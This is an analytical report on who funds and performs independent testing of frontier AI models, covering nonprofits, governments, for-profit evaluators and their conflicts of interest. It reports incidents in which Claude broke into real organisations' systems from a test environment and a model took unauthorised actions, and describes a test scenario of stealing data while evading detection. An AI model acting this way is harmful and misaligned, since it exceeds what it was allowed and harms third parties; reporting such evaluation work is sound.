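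Barnes said then that hiring had limited METR's growth more than fundraising had. In an appeal for donations on the Effective Altruism Forum, METR also said that finding excellent researchers was the central constraint, but added that fundraising constrained recruitment "to some degree", especially given how fast pay at AI companies was rising. Barnes had made a similar point in the interview, acknowledging that more money would let METR pay more and attract more people, and would give its leaders more time for other things.

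Donors have since provided much more, and METR has used some of it to hire. Its mid-2026 progress report mentions recruits from leading PhD programmes, contractors who became full-time staff, and an experienced chief operating officer. METR's *Careers* now promises base salaries competitive with those at the top AI labs, though base salaries exclude shares. The evaluated companies therefore largely set what donors must pay for independent evaluation, and that amount rises whenever those companies do well.

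Barnes said that if donations fell short, METR could charge for more of its services or press AI companies to put more into a pooled fund. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, had already set up a small one, the AI Safety Fund, with contributions from developers. Barnes put its size at about $10 million and said such sums were "pocket change" for the companies. Apollo was one of 11 recipients that shared more than $5 million from the fund, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees*.

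## Whether path dependence explains the pattern

Nonprofits and governments began testing frontier models when almost nobody was selling such tests. That could explain why they still produce most of the public results, but only if path dependence made their early lead last. *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY* (David, 1985) defines a path-dependent sequence as one in which events far in the past, including some that happen mostly by chance, can have an important influence on the eventual outcome.

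### How an early lead can last

David's example was the typewriter keyboard. Christopher Latham Sholes applied for a patent on a typewriter in 1867. Its typebars jammed when a typist struck keys in quick succession, so Sholes spent years rearranging the keys by trial and error. The arms maker Remington took over manufacturing in 1873 and finished the QWERTY layout. Early sales were poor, and the United States probably had little more than 5,000 QWERTY machines at the start of the 1880s. Rival designs soon avoided the jamming, and some had a more sensible keyboard. Yet between 1895 and 1905 the main makers of those rivals began to offer QWERTY too.

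Touch typing made the difference. It appeared in the late 1880s, and its inventors designed it for Remington's keyboard. David argues that three conditions then locked QWERTY in:

- **Interrelated parts.** A machine was worth more if typists knew its layout, and knowing a layout was worth more if many offices had the machine.
- **Economies of scale.** Each new QWERTY typist or machine lowered the cost of QWERTY for the next user.
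- **Investments that are hard to reverse.** A manufacturer could change its keyboard cheaply, but a trained typist could not easily relearn one.

Arthur (1983) modeled this kind of story mathematically in *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events*. Two technologies, A and B, compete for buyers who arrive in random order. Half of the buyers prefer A and half prefer B, but everyone also gains from choosing what earlier buyers chose, which economists call increasing returns. Suppose A is worth 10 points more than B to a buyer who prefers it, and each earlier buyer of a technology adds 2 points to its value. That buyer will choose B once B is more than five buyers ahead, because the lead is then worth more than the preference. The same holds in reverse for buyers who prefer B.

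At first, each buyer chooses their favourite, and the lead changes at random, like the tally in a series of coin tosses. Eventually, chance pushes the lead past one of the two thresholds, and from then on every buyer chooses the leading technology.

Arthur concluded that the result may be inefficient even though every buyer chose sensibly, and that a small subsidy may not change it. He also concluded that nobody can predict the winner just from knowing what buyers want, and that small early events don't average out, whereas they would if each purchase made the next one less attractive. The published version, *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (1989), adds that buyers' expectations about what others will choose can make lock-in worse.

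The economists Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis disputed the keyboard story in "The Fable of the Keys" (1990). David had cited US Navy experiments from the 1940s in which switching typists to the rival Dvorak layout repaid the cost of retraining within ten days. Liebowitz and Margolis replied that August Dvorak, who held the patent, had probably been involved in those experiments, and that a later government study found no case for switching. If QWERTY is about as good as the alternatives, its survival needs no special explanation.

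Liebowitz and Margolis made a wider objection in 1995, that "path dependence" covers three different situations. Early events may lead to one of several equally good outcomes, lead to an outcome that people regret only with hindsight, or leave people stuck with something they could have improved at a reasonable cost. Only the last is a market failure, and Liebowitz and Margolis expected it to be rare because somebody could usually profit from fixing it.

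David (1997), in *Path Dependence and the Quest for Historical Economics*, answered that their classification was of limited use and that path dependence is neither necessary nor sufficient for market failure. The two sides are closer on that last point than the tone of the dispute suggests. Nonprofits could owe their position in AI evaluation entirely to an early start and still be the best organisations for the job.

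### An urn with four balls

A simpler model, called a Pólya urn, shows how much a head start can matter on its own. The urn starts with three white balls, representing evaluations by nonprofits, and one black ball, representing an evaluation by a firm. A ball is repeatedly drawn at random and put back with another of the same colour. Each new engagement therefore goes to nonprofits or firms with a probability equal to their share of all engagements so far. David used a more general version to describe the competition between keyboards.

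The first draw has a 75% chance of being white, which would raise the nonprofit share from 75% to 80%. Otherwise the share falls to 60%. The average of these two results, weighted by their chances, is 0.75 × 80% + 0.25 × 60% = 75%, the same as before the draw. Each later draw also leaves the average unchanged, so the long-run nonprofit share averages 75%.

In any single run, however, the share can settle at a quite different value. Mailler (2023) explains in *The Enduring Appeal of the Probabilist's Urn* that the long-run shares follow a beta distribution, a curve whose shape here depends only on the starting balls. With three white balls and one black, the chance that the nonprofit share ends up below some value *x* is *x*³. That chance is ⅛ for a share of one half, so nonprofits finish with a majority 87.5% of the time. If the urn starts with one ball of each colour, every long-run share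 is equally likely.

| Starting engagements, nonprofit to commercial | Average long-run nonprofit share | Chance of a nonprofit majority |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 1 | 50% | 50% |
| 3 to 1 | 75% | 87.5% |
| 30 to 10 | 75% | Over 99.9% |

These starting numbers are invented. The last row starts at the same 75% as the row above it, but adding one engagement to 40 barely changes that share, so chance is much less likely to overturn the lead. If evaluation works like this, a few commercial contracts in 2023 would have helped firms more than the same number would today.

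The simple urn preserves a lead but doesn't increase it. One colour can take over completely only if the feedback is stronger, so that a type with 75% of past engagements has more than a 75% chance of the next. David cites a theorem by Arthur and colleagues that one colour's share approaches 100% with certainty when the urn has unbounded increasing returns.

A small change in the opposite direction makes the head start irrelevant. If every draw adds two balls of the colour drawn and one of the other, each colour's share tends towards 50%, even when the urn starts with a thousand white balls and one black. This follows from a general result that Mailler describes for urns in which each colour helps to produce the other. Whether an early lead in evaluation lasts therefore depends on who benefits from an evaluator's experience. If nonprofits publish their methods and their former staff can start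 companies, their competitors benefit from some of that experience.

### What could keep early evaluators ahead

David (1994), in *Why Are Institutions the 'Carriers of History'?*, argued that path dependence applies to organisations as well as to technologies such as keyboards. This is not obvious, but he gave three reasons. People coordinate by following precedent, because each expects the others to do so. An organisation's channels for passing on information, like durable equipment, are expensive to build and awkward to replace. And its rules have to fit together, so it is hard to change one alone. All three reasons could apply to a developer that already has a contract, a security procedure and contacts for working with one evaluator.

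Of the possible feedbacks, past access fits this description best. METR went from informal pilots on an early version of GPT-4 to studying the most capable internal models of four developers, and each project probably made the next easier to arrange. But METR also became better at its work over those years, and the models became more worrying, so access might have grown anyway. METR's early lead also didn't keep for-profit firms out, since Irregular assessed GPT-6 Astra.

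The effect of reputation is harder to establish. The same few outside evaluators recur in different developers' system cards, which could be because a good name brings in more work or because hardly anybody else could do it. For benchmarks, Dave and colleagues cite research showing that adoption concentrates on a few canonical datasets. But most of the benchmarks highlighted in developers' 2025 announcements appeared in only one company's announcements.

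Anecdotal evidence of staff networks is plentiful. Barnes, Christiano and Irving all came to their evaluation jobs from developers or another nonprofit, and people with such backgrounds have useful contacts. But they can take those contacts to a new employer, including a commercial one. A shortage of staff also weakens lock-in, because an evaluator that can't hire enough people has to turn away projects, which may then go to others.

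Reusable tests become outdated quickly, which limits the advantage of having built them first. Esposito and Zhang (2026), in *The Benchmark Ceiling*, model a benchmark as a set of questions, each most informative when its difficulty is close to the limit of what the best models can do. As models improve, the easy questions no longer distinguish between them, and someone has to write harder ones. SuperGLUE, a test of language understanding, lasted only eighteen months before models passed the human level. Typists, by contrast, could use their training for a whole career. Evaluators also share some of their tools. Inspect, the British institute's testing software, is free for anyone to use, including firms.

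The best-documented way an early lead could reinforce itself is through repeat funding. Coefficient Giving has funded Epoch AI repeatedly, and METR has recently raised far more than it received in 2024. A donor that already knows an organisation has less to investigate before the next grant. But the donors may have been happy with the work. Evidence of inertia would be cases in which donors renewed grants to weaker evaluators while better newcomers went unfunded, and one can't identify such cases from a list of grants.

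These feedbacks make it believable that early evaluators kept an advantage over similar newcomers. They explain much less convincingly why nonprofits *as a type* would stay ahead of firms. Switching keyboards was hard for a typist, but an evaluator can change its legal form, as Apollo Research did in 2026, without having to give up its staff, methods or contacts.

### Why safety donors stepped in

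Leicht says safety donors kept evaluators running early on, but also filled a gap in the market. Assurance services, which test a narrower range of capabilities and risks, already have paying customers. Safety evaluations have relied on grants and government contracts, and they affect policy only if rules or release decisions depend on their results.

The timing of government money supports the idea of a market gap. Britain funded its taskforce before METR received its largest grants and in the same year that Apollo started. A donor and a government, which are very different payers, both funded work that companies had largely not taken up. That would be unlikely if the whole pattern came from one donor's early enthusiasm. The two weren't fully independent, because people moved between the nonprofits and the institutes, but the British government made its own spending decisions.

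Leicht thinks the arrangement has become a political weakness. Some funders of evaluators also support policy organisations that want governments to require evaluations, so opponents can say that these organisations are lobbying to bring income to evaluators with the same funders. An evaluator that becomes a company may still face this suspicion. Dan Hendrycks, an AI safety researcher, was involved both in drafting SB-1047, a Californian AI safety bill, and in Gray Swan, a for-profit evaluator. This conflict of interest was eventually resolved, but Leicht argues that it reduced political support for the bill in the meantime.

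As a remedy, Leicht suggests a stricter division of labour. For-profit evaluators with weaker ties to the safety movement would do the testing, and government institutes or civil society groups with no stake in the industry would hire them and decide what they test. Firms would replace nonprofits as evaluators, while taxpayers and donors would still pay. The essay is an argument about politics and offers no data on commercial demand, so it can't settle whether customers would have refused to pay. It does show that explaining who pays for evaluations doesn't necessarily explain which kind of organisation carries them out.

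### Results that everyone can use

Even without knowing the history, an economist might expect donors and governments to pay for public evaluations, because a published result is a public good. One person's use of it doesn't reduce what is available to others, and it is hard to exclude people who haven't paid. When an evaluator reports that a model broke into a simulated company network, regulators, customers, journalists and rival developers can all read the result without paying.

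Esposito and Zhang analyze how this affects spending on benchmarks. In their model, a benchmark is more valid when its questions better distinguish between leading models, and maintaining validity costs money. Someone acting for everyone's benefit would keep spending until another dollar produced only a dollar of total benefit. A private producer receives only a fraction α of the benefit, so it stops spending sooner.

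Suppose, for illustration, that spending *I* million dollars on an evaluation is worth 4√*I* million dollars to society. The best amount to spend is then $4 million, which produces $8 million in benefits. A firm that can collect only a quarter of the benefits does best by spending $250,000, a sixteenth of the best amount, because only the first few improvements are worth paying for to the firm. A different formula would change the ratio, but the firm would still spend too little.

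The size of α for real evaluations is unknown, and Esposito and Zhang list it among the questions that still need research. Their data are about costs. On micro1, a platform that supplies professionals for AI training and evaluation, people who did the hardest quarter of tasks earned a premium about 28 percentage points higher than people who did the easiest quarter. This supports the claim that good, difficult test questions are expensive, but it doesn't show how much of the benefit a firm can collect. The data also come from a company that sells this kind of labour.

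The argument also has a gap, because an evaluator doesn't need to charge every reader if one buyer will pay the full cost. A developer may buy a test for its own use, to get early warning of problems or a result to show customers, and publishing the findings afterwards costs very little. OpenAI paid for FrontierMath, for example, and many people outside OpenAI have learned from its scores.

The public-good problem is therefore worst when the benefit goes mainly to people other than the developer. One example is a test of whether a model would help a stranger make a biological weapon. Most of the people the result might protect will never be the developer's customers, and a bad result could delay a product. Esposito and Zhang add that companies have a reason to steer benchmarks towards what their own models do well, and expect the market to produce too few independent tests and too many flattering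 ones. They recommend lasting public or quasi-public investment in tests with secret questions but open procedures.

This explains who pays better than path dependence does, because the shortage of commercial money would have arisen no matter who started first. But it doesn't show who should do the testing, since a government could buy public evaluations from a for-profit firm, as it does bridges.

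### Trusting a test that is hard to check

The legal scholar Henry Hansmann argued in "The Role of Nonprofit Enterprise" (1980) that buyers have reason to prefer nonprofits when they can't tell whether they got what they paid for. A donor who pays for food aid in a distant country, for example, will probably never see it arrive. A company could skimp on the aid and hand the savings to its owners. A nonprofit can't legally distribute its profits to the people who control it, so it has less to gain from cheating, and donors have more reason to trust it.

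This problem affects both AI models and the evaluations of them. Dave and colleagues describe model capabilities as a credence good, meaning that buyers can't assess their quality directly, so they rely on test scores. Readers can't easily check the evaluator's work either. An evaluator who makes little effort to bring out a dangerous ability will find less of it, which the developer might even prefer, and the report may look much the same as one from an evaluator who tried hard.

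People in the field act as if nonprofit status mattered to readers. METR refuses developers' money, and Apollo's founders worried about the incentives that selling audits would create. These examples show what evaluators think their readers want, but they don't measure whether readers trust nonprofits more.

Financial auditing fits Hansmann's theory poorly. Few investors can tell whether an auditor checked a company's accounts carefully, yet for-profit firms do most audits. Professional rules, regulators and the threat of lawsuits have to provide some of the trust that nonprofit status otherwise would. These safeguards don't always work, as the collapse of the energy company Enron showed.

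Being a nonprofit also solves only part of the problem, because nonprofits still depend on developers for access. Who chooses the auditor may matter more. *Public vs Private Bodies* (Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, 2024) reviews research on auditing and concludes that auditors chosen by the company they audit tend to be lenient so that the company will choose them again. An auditor appointed by a public body has more reason to do good work, because it wants that body to appoint it again.

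### Nine other industries

If governments test AI models only because of how the field began, there is no reason to expect their role to resemble the one they play in other industries. Stein and colleagues compared nine systems of checks in other industries, eight in the United States and one in the European Union. For each system, they looked at who developed the rules, who collected the evidence and who judged it.

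They also scored each case from 1 (low) to 3 (high) on up to seven factors: how uncertain the risk is, how badly it could hurt outsiders, how much public attention it gets, how concentrated the market is, how costly it is to verify a company's claims, how sensitive the information is, and how rare the necessary skills are.

| What is checked | Average score | Stages in which government takes part |
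|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity of nuclear plants | 2.66 | All three |
| Aircraft safety | 2.43 | All three |
| Medical software | 2.29 | All three |
| Large online platforms (EU) | 2.00 | All three |
| Cybersecurity of defence contractors | 1.86 | Two |
| Cybersecurity of power grids | 1.86 | One |
| Credit ratings of securities | 1.50 | One |
| Company accounts | 1.43 | One |
| Radio-frequency devices | 1.43 | One |

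The match is remarkably close, perhaps too close, since the same team chose the cases, the measures and the cut-offs, and admits that the cut-offs are somewhat arbitrary. Some of the measures are also crude. The score for public attention comes from the number of Google News results, and the score for uncertainty depends partly on how many pages of international standards exist. Stein and colleagues don't measure whether any of the nine systems works well, and they say that history and politics also shaped the systems. Even so, governments seem to do more of the checking where mistakes could hurt many outsiders and where the evidence is sensitive, and historical accidents alone would be unlikely to produce that pattern.

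The average score for advanced AI ranges from 1.7 to 2.86. The low end is below the score for defence contractors' cybersecurity and the high end is above the score for nuclear plants, so the comparison can't give a single answer for the industry. Stein and colleagues therefore divide the work by type of test. They recommend that public bodies take a direct part in tests for critical risks when those tests require more access than an ordinary user has. Private firms, under public supervision, could run standard benchmarks and check companies' internal governance and most of their security.

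Zero Energy, the British institute's simulated company network, is on the government side of that line because the institute needed models with their safeguards off and the results were relevant to national security. A bias test on a released model would be on the private side. Neither the scores nor the recommendation would explain why universities and nonprofits already do much of that testing.

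Donor-funded nonprofits hardly appear in the comparison, partly because it covers checks required by regulation and leaves out one-off audits by civil society groups. But the main system of checks does not seem to depend on philanthropy in any of the nine industries. The donors' role in AI therefore looks more like a product of the field's early, unregulated years than the government's role does.

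The division of labour in these industries also changed over time. Stein and colleagues found that public bodies in aviation, medicine and nuclear cybersecurity learned from continued access to information, wrote more standardised guidelines, and gradually let private auditors take over some of the checking, so an early public lead helped to create a private market. Private companies can also pay where the government does the testing. Stein and colleagues recommend funding AI institutes and outside auditors from both public budgets and industry fees.

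### What to expect when developers pay

So far, there have been few commercial evaluators, and public results have come mostly from nonprofits and governments. These explanations try to account for the same facts, but they predict different outcomes when developers start spending heavily on outside tests.

| Explanation | Who would do the testing | What the public would see |
|---|---|---|
| Path dependence | Established evaluators would keep most of the work, even against equally good newcomers | The same few names behind most published results |
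| Public goods | Whoever is most useful to the developer | Much more testing, but little growth in published results unless a law or contract requires publication |
| Trust | Nonprofits and governments would keep the most disputed tests, unless regulators found another way to make firms trustworthy | Readers would give less weight to results that the developer bought |
| Risk and sensitivity, as in the nine industries | Governments would keep the tests that need secrets or deep access, and firms would take over the standardised ones | Public reports depending on what each set of rules requires |

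METR complicates the first prediction. Its early lead should help it win paid work, but its policy forbids taking money from developers. That work would go to established evaluators that accept such payment, and a nonprofit could lose market share for reasons unrelated to the quality of its tests.

The results could also be mixed. An established evaluator might turn into a company, keep its clients and publish less, which would fit both path dependence and the public-good argument. Counting nonprofit evaluators would miss the kept clients and the reduced publishing, so it would be more useful to record who paid for each evaluation, who chose the evaluator and whether the results were published. If paid testing grew quickly and published results grew just as fast without any rule requiring it, the public-good explanation would be much weaker. If a capable new firm soon got the same access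 as METR, the case for path dependence would be weaker. The case for trust would also be weaker if regulators and other readers relied on that firm's published findings as readily as on a nonprofit's.

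## What for-profit evaluators sell

A few firms already test frontier models before release, as METR does, but they work as paid suppliers. Only some of what they sell produces results that the public can read.

### Contract tests for developers

Irregular, an Israeli security company, puts unreleased models through simulated cyberattacks. Its paper *Introducing Frontier AI Security* describes testing whether a model could be misused in an attack and how well the model withstands attacks. Irregular's customers include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, and it also works with the UK government.

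Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* describes a typical job as thousands of simulations on at least two models, the one due for release and another for comparison, with a turnaround of about 48 to 72 hours. In one scenario, the model has to help a malicious employee steal data from a medium-sized company by exploring its systems, finding private keys and extracting the data while trying to avoid detection. Developers could build such scenarios themselves, but Anthropic says in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) that outside partners offer more varied ones than it could build alone, as well as an independent assessment.

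Outsiders mostly have to infer who owns a result from who publishes it. The developer usually publishes it in its system card, although Irregular published its own assessment of GPT-6 Astra.

Gray Swan, which grew out of research at Carnegie Mellon University, runs Arena, a continuous competition in which more than 15,000 researchers and security professionals attack AI models. The company's funding announcement, *Gray Swan, The AI Security Company Trusted by Every Major Frontier Lab* (Link, 2026), reports over 20 customers and citations in 11 recent system cards. Developers learn from the competition how people broke their models. Gray Swan uses the records of these attacks, which number more than a million, to train two products it can sell to everyone else. Shade automatically attacks a customer's AI system to find weaknesses, and Cygnal blocks dangerous behaviour while the system is running.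 One of Gray Swan's investors writes in Madrona's *Defining The Frontier of AI Security* that the product and the work for developers "are the same work".

### Private benchmarks and leaderboards

Vals AI measures how well models do the work of lawyers, bankers, engineers and doctors. Developers pay to find out how their models perform, and other companies pay for help choosing a model. Vals AI keeps its test questions private so that nobody can train models on them. It publishes scores and some of the software it uses to run the tests. It also publishes separate sets of sample questions, according to 8VC's *Announcing Our Investment in Vals*.

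According to Sacra, a market research firm, the evaluator's public benchmarks make its private evaluations credible enough to sell. Press coverage of the scores attracts customers, whose data and expertise improve the next benchmark. This partly solves the public-good problem, because the evaluator earns money from scores that anyone can read for free.

The evaluations a firm publishes for free tend to resemble those it sells. A firm that sells to banks and law firms has good reason to publish benchmarks on finance and law, and less reason to publish one on biological weapons. Vals AI does go beyond its paying markets, though. *About Vals* mentions a benchmark, built with two nonprofits, on whether AI can be trusted to answer questions about SNAP, the US food aid programme. Krishnan (2026), in *Series A*, also announced a cyber benchmark built with academics.

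Artificial Analysis, which ranks models on quality, speed and price, charges for more detailed data. A subscription costs $417 a month per user, according to its *Access the world's leading insights on AI*, and large organisations can order custom benchmarks of models or hardware. Its independence policy forbids model providers from paying for results, changes of method or a place on the site. As stated, the policy doesn't stop them from buying subscriptions or custom benchmarks.

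Scale AI sells developers data for training their models. It also runs a leaderboard that ranks models on hidden questions that its own experts write and mark.

### Software and certificates

Some companies prefer to buy a tool rather than a test. HiddenLayer, based in Texas, sells software that protects companies' AI systems while they run, and it is now expanding to protect AI coding agents. Customers pay for the software and have little reason to publish its alerts, which concern their own systems. Vals AI has a tool for testing before use, Vals Smith, which turns a company's own code into a private coding benchmark. Such products may prevent a lot of harm, but they produce almost no public evaluations.

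Audit firms sell certificates. In January 2025, the American firm Schellman certified Anthropic under ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for how organisations manage AI. The standard covers matters such as responsibilities, risk assessments and record-keeping, so an organisation could meet it and still release a dangerous model. The certified company pays for the audit and receives a detailed report, while outsiders usually see only the certificate. The certification market is still small. *Who Evaluates the Evaluators?*, from Fathom, a donor-funded nonprofit that promotes independent checks on AI, describes the wider field as growing but young.

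| Product | Example | Who pays | Who controls the results | What the public sees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contract tests | Irregular, Gray Swan | Developers | Mostly the developer | Summaries in system cards, sometimes a separate report |
| Private benchmarks | Vals AI | Developers and other companies | The firm for its public rankings, probably the customer for private tests | Scores and sample questions |
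| Benchmark data | Artificial Analysis | Subscribers | The firm | Rankings, with less detail than subscribers get |
| Monitoring software | HiddenLayer | Companies that use AI | The customer | Almost nothing |
| Certification | Schellman | The certified company | The audit firm decides, and the company holds the report | A certificate |

### Apollo Research becomes a company

Apollo Research was already doing paid work when it was a nonprofit. The British institute contracted it to develop tests for deception, and it also lists consulting for an AI company on its safety policy. Donations remained hard to find. In December 2024, it was still looking for donors who would commit at least a million dollars on a recurring basis, and its leaders were spending a lot of their time on fundraising (Apollo Research, 2024).

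On 20 January 2026, Apollo announced that it was leaving its fiscal sponsor, the charity that had given it a legal home, to become a public benefit corporation. Apollo Research (2026) gave two main reasons. Demand for its research and evaluations was growing quickly, and it expected a nonprofit to have trouble keeping up. Safety research and tools had also, in its view, fallen far behind the risks, and a company could more easily grow large enough to help. Apollo also expected AI safety to become a large market and wanted to shape that market. The difficulty of finding donors probably made the decision easier, though Apollo didn't mention it as a reason.

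The venture capital firm 50Y led Apollo's seed round, an early investment meant to pay for product development. The other investors were Juniper Ventures, Macroscopic Ventures, Common Metal, SAIF, Ocean Investment, Progress Fund, Srikar Varadaraj, Sarah Meyohas and Bryan Johnson. Apollo said investors had offered more than it needed, but it didn't publish the amount.

A separate product team at Apollo now turns its research into tools, starting with software that monitors and controls AI coding agents. Apollo planned to sell first to companies at the forefront of building or using such agents, and later to a broader market. Donors would continue to pay for some of its governance work and research.

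The new company also needed the intellectual property that the nonprofit had developed, partly with donors' money. Apollo hired an outside firm to value it, and the company paid the nonprofit that amount. Apollo had not decided the nonprofit's future, but it said the remaining money would go towards the same mission, for example by helping others enter the evaluations field.

Finally, Apollo reserved seats on its board for "mission directors", who must be independent of the company and its funders and have a mandate to put the mission first. One of the board's three seats was reserved, and the sixth will be too if the board grows that large. The first mission director is Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who leads the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group.

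Apollo has kept publishing since the conversion. In a pilot with OpenAI, six Apollo staff are working inside OpenAI for four months to assess the alignment of its models. In *About Apollo*, Apollo Research promises two public reports but does not say who is paying for the pilot. The agreement lets Apollo explain what the reports can and cannot establish.

### How far Apollo's safeguards go

Buying the intellectual property addresses one risk, that insiders could profit from donor-funded research without paying for it. An outside valuation makes this less likely, although Apollo didn't publish the price. The purchase doesn't affect how the company behaves afterwards.

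A mission director sees what the rest of the board sees and can object before a decision is final. But the other two directors can outvote Kokotajlo, and two reserved seats on a board of six would still carry only a third of the votes. Apollo has not announced that mission directors can veto important decisions, such as selling the company or agreeing to keep results secret, or explained who can remove them. Kokotajlo's strongest source of influence may be the threat to resign publicly, which is credible because Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024 after losing confidence that it would act responsibly.

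The legal form adds a little protection. In Delaware, where many American companies register, the directors of a public benefit corporation have to balance profit against its public purpose and the interests of people it affects. But if they don't, only shareholders with a large enough stake can sue them, not members of the public who depend on Apollo's findings.

The separate product team is the safeguard most likely to come under pressure. The separation can keep salespeople away from the evaluations, but both teams seek the same customers, and Apollo lists its chief executive, Marius Hobbhahn, under both leadership and "Monitoring & Product". If a developer bought Apollo's monitoring software and also had Apollo evaluate how well the developer controls its agents, a bad result would be a criticism of Apollo's own product. Apollo could avoid this conflict by refusing to evaluate developers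 that buy its software, but it hasn't announced such a rule.

None of these safeguards can stop a developer from dropping Apollo after an unwelcome report, but nonprofit status couldn't either.

### Capital, pay, speed and capacity

The usual argument for firms is that they can raise more money, and many have. Irregular (2025) announced $80 million in funding. Its valuation that year was $450 million, according to CNBC, as relayed by 凤凰网科技's *美AI三巨头翻车牵出这家以色列小公司，它是谁、做错了什么？* (2026). By September 2026 it was raising more at a valuation of $1.5 billion, though the deal was not final, according to Globes' *Irregular raising funds at $1.5b valuation* (2026). Gray Swan raised $40 million in May 2026, and Vals AI raised $40 million in August at a valuation of $400 million. In September, Arghire's *HiddenLayer Raises $100 Million for AI Runtime Security* (2026) reported HiddenLayer's $100 million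 raise.

Revenue figures are vaguer. Irregular reported annual revenue of "millions" in 2025. Krishnan wrote that Vals AI's revenue had grown eightfold compared with all of 2025, but gave no starting figure.

The funding gap between nonprofits and for-profit firms is smaller than it might appear from these numbers. METR's recent commitments from donors, for example, come to nearly as much as Irregular's 2025 round. The more important difference is what the money is for. Gray Swan's investors are funding more sales work, a larger team and closer partnerships with developers. Mindgard, another security firm, will spend its $30 million on engineering, sales and marketing, according to Lancaster University's *Major funding boost for Lancaster AI spin-out company*.

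The money is also going mostly to security. AI security took more than one in three cybersecurity seed funding deals in the third quarter of 2026, when the total number of those deals fell (Zorz, 2026). Companies that are afraid of being hacked are obvious customers for security. It is harder to say who would buy a test of whether a model is hiding its goals, apart from the handful of companies that build such models.

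Still, testing needs capital. When Artificial Analysis disclosed what it spent on testing reasoning models, *Benchmarking Costs Climb* reported that such costs were making the work difficult for startups and academic labs. For-profit firms can also offer employees equity, which METR, a nonprofit, cannot.

There is good evidence that for-profit evaluators work quickly. A developer about to release a model can use results that arrive in three days, and Artificial Analysis typically aims to benchmark leading models within 24 hours of release. Their capacity is less clear, and commercial money has not yet ended the shortage of people who can do the work. Gray Swan can draw on thousands of outside testers, but Irregular had only 50 employees in September 2026. The startup founder Sandeep Bhimireddy told CNBC that Irregular was one of the few organisations able to do its kind of advanced security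 testing, along with METR and Apollo.

### When the supplier has bad news

The main objection to firms is that they keep customers' secrets. In July 2026, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 runs of its cybersecurity tests and found six in which its model Claude had reached the internet from or while using Irregular's test environment and broken into real organisations' systems. Three organisations were affected. Anthropic had told Claude that it had no internet access, but it did have access because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular. In four of the six runs, Claude attacked a real company whose web address matched the name of a company Irregular had invented.

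Anthropic told Irregular about its incident on 27 July and the public on 30 July. OpenAI and Meta disclosed similar incidents in August, and Google did so in September. In *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart*, Constantin (2026) reported that Irregular had told the developers concerned by late July and later confirmed that all four disclosures were part of the same issue. For weeks, the incidents looked unrelated to readers, although Irregular, which supplied all four companies, knew they were connected.

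Irregular published its own account in August and said it had timed the report to follow its customers' statements. It explained the mistake over the company name and said such incidents occurred in fewer than 1 in 10,000 advanced simulations, but didn't give the total number. The computer scientist Alan Woodward complained in The Record's *Irregular faces criticism over ‘spin’ in AI hacking postmortem* that "nothing in the post is falsifiable by an outside reader".

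The British institute had a similar problem that summer. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a test in which the institute deliberately gave one of the company's models internet access and the model took unauthorised actions. The institute named the models involved, counted the incidents, reported when it detected them and promised an independent review. It was much more open about its mistakes, but the comparison doesn't show that government testers are more careful.

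The difference probably owes more to Irregular's position as a supplier than to the profit motive, since Anthropic is also a for-profit company and published detailed figures. A full account would have exposed four customers, each with its own lawyers and timetable. The firm doesn't seem to have lost much business over the episode. Its co-founder Omer Nevo told Globes that its work with the leading developers had deepened.

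### Selling data to the companies being ranked

Another objection is that some evaluators sell other products to the companies they evaluate. *Peeking Behind Closed Doors* (Bansal and Maini, 2024) uses Scale AI as its main example. A company that sells training data and also runs a leaderboard has a financial reason to choose questions that suit its data customers. Bansal and Maini argue that its rankings could be biased even if everyone acts honestly. If the same experts write the training answers and judge the test answers, customers' models will learn to write what those judges like.

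Bansal and Maini tested this second idea with AI models in place of the experts. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet each answered 10,000 instructions. The researchers trained one copy of a Mistral model on GPT-4o's answers and another on Claude's. Both copies then responded to 805 new prompts, and GPT-4o and Claude each judged which response to each prompt was better.

| Judge | Preferred the copy trained on GPT-4o's answers | Preferred the copy trained on Claude's answers |
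|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 407 (50.7%) | 396 (49.3%) |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 314 (39.1%) | 489 (60.9%) |

The two judges differed by 93 choices, and each favored the copy trained on its own answers. Neutral judges with the same standards should roughly agree. Replacing GPT-4o with Claude as the judge lowered the first copy's rating from 1003 to 959 on a chess-style scale.

Bansal and Maini also calculate a "self-bias" of 12.9% for GPT-4o and 10.5% for Claude, and suggest that the two may judge differently. The percentages don't support that suggestion or show which judge is more biased, because both come from the same gap of 93 choices, divided by different totals. The experiment also doesn't show how biased Scale AI's leaderboard is, because a varied group of human experts may share fewer habits than the outputs of one AI model. It does show that the problem can arise without any cheating.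 Maini also worked at DatologyAI, a company that curates training data.

One defence of for-profit evaluators is that favouritism would destroy their product. Sacra's *Neutrality Built Into Arena's Model* applies this argument to Arena, a company unrelated to Gray Swan's competition, which runs a leaderboard based on users' votes. Users compare two answers without knowing which models wrote them, and only these anonymous votes count towards the official rankings. Developers can pay for evaluations that use the same system, but these would lose much of their value if developers suspected that rankings were for sale. Sacra's *Vals AI Independent Evaluation Lab*, however, calls Scale AI weaker as a neutral referee because it sells so much else.

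The reply is more convincing against open favouritism, which rivals have every reason to expose, than against tastes that the company and its customers share and may not notice. Private testing can also distort scores. A developer that tests several versions of a model before release and launches only the top scorer will benefit from luck, even if every vote is honest. Bansal and Maini recommend that evaluators publish a statement of their financial interests and that different organisations do the training and the evaluation. Publishing a statement would cost little, but a company like Scale AI would lose part of its business if it had to separate the two.

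A paid evaluator might also be tempted to exaggerate a model's dangers. Leicht points out that an alarming result can help a developer by advertising how capable its model is.

### Hendrycks, Gray Swan and SB 1047

California's SB 1047 would have required developers of the largest models to hire an outside auditor every year. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, whose lobbying arm co-sponsored the bill in 2024. He had a conflict of interest because he had also co-founded Gray Swan, which critics said might sell those audits.

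Hendrycks gave up the shares in response, as a signal of good faith, and challenged the venture capitalists who opposed the bill to give up their own stakes in AI companies. The challenge was fair, since many opponents also had money at risk. But he removed his direct financial interest only after the criticism had begun. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill that September, and there is no good evidence that this dispute was why.

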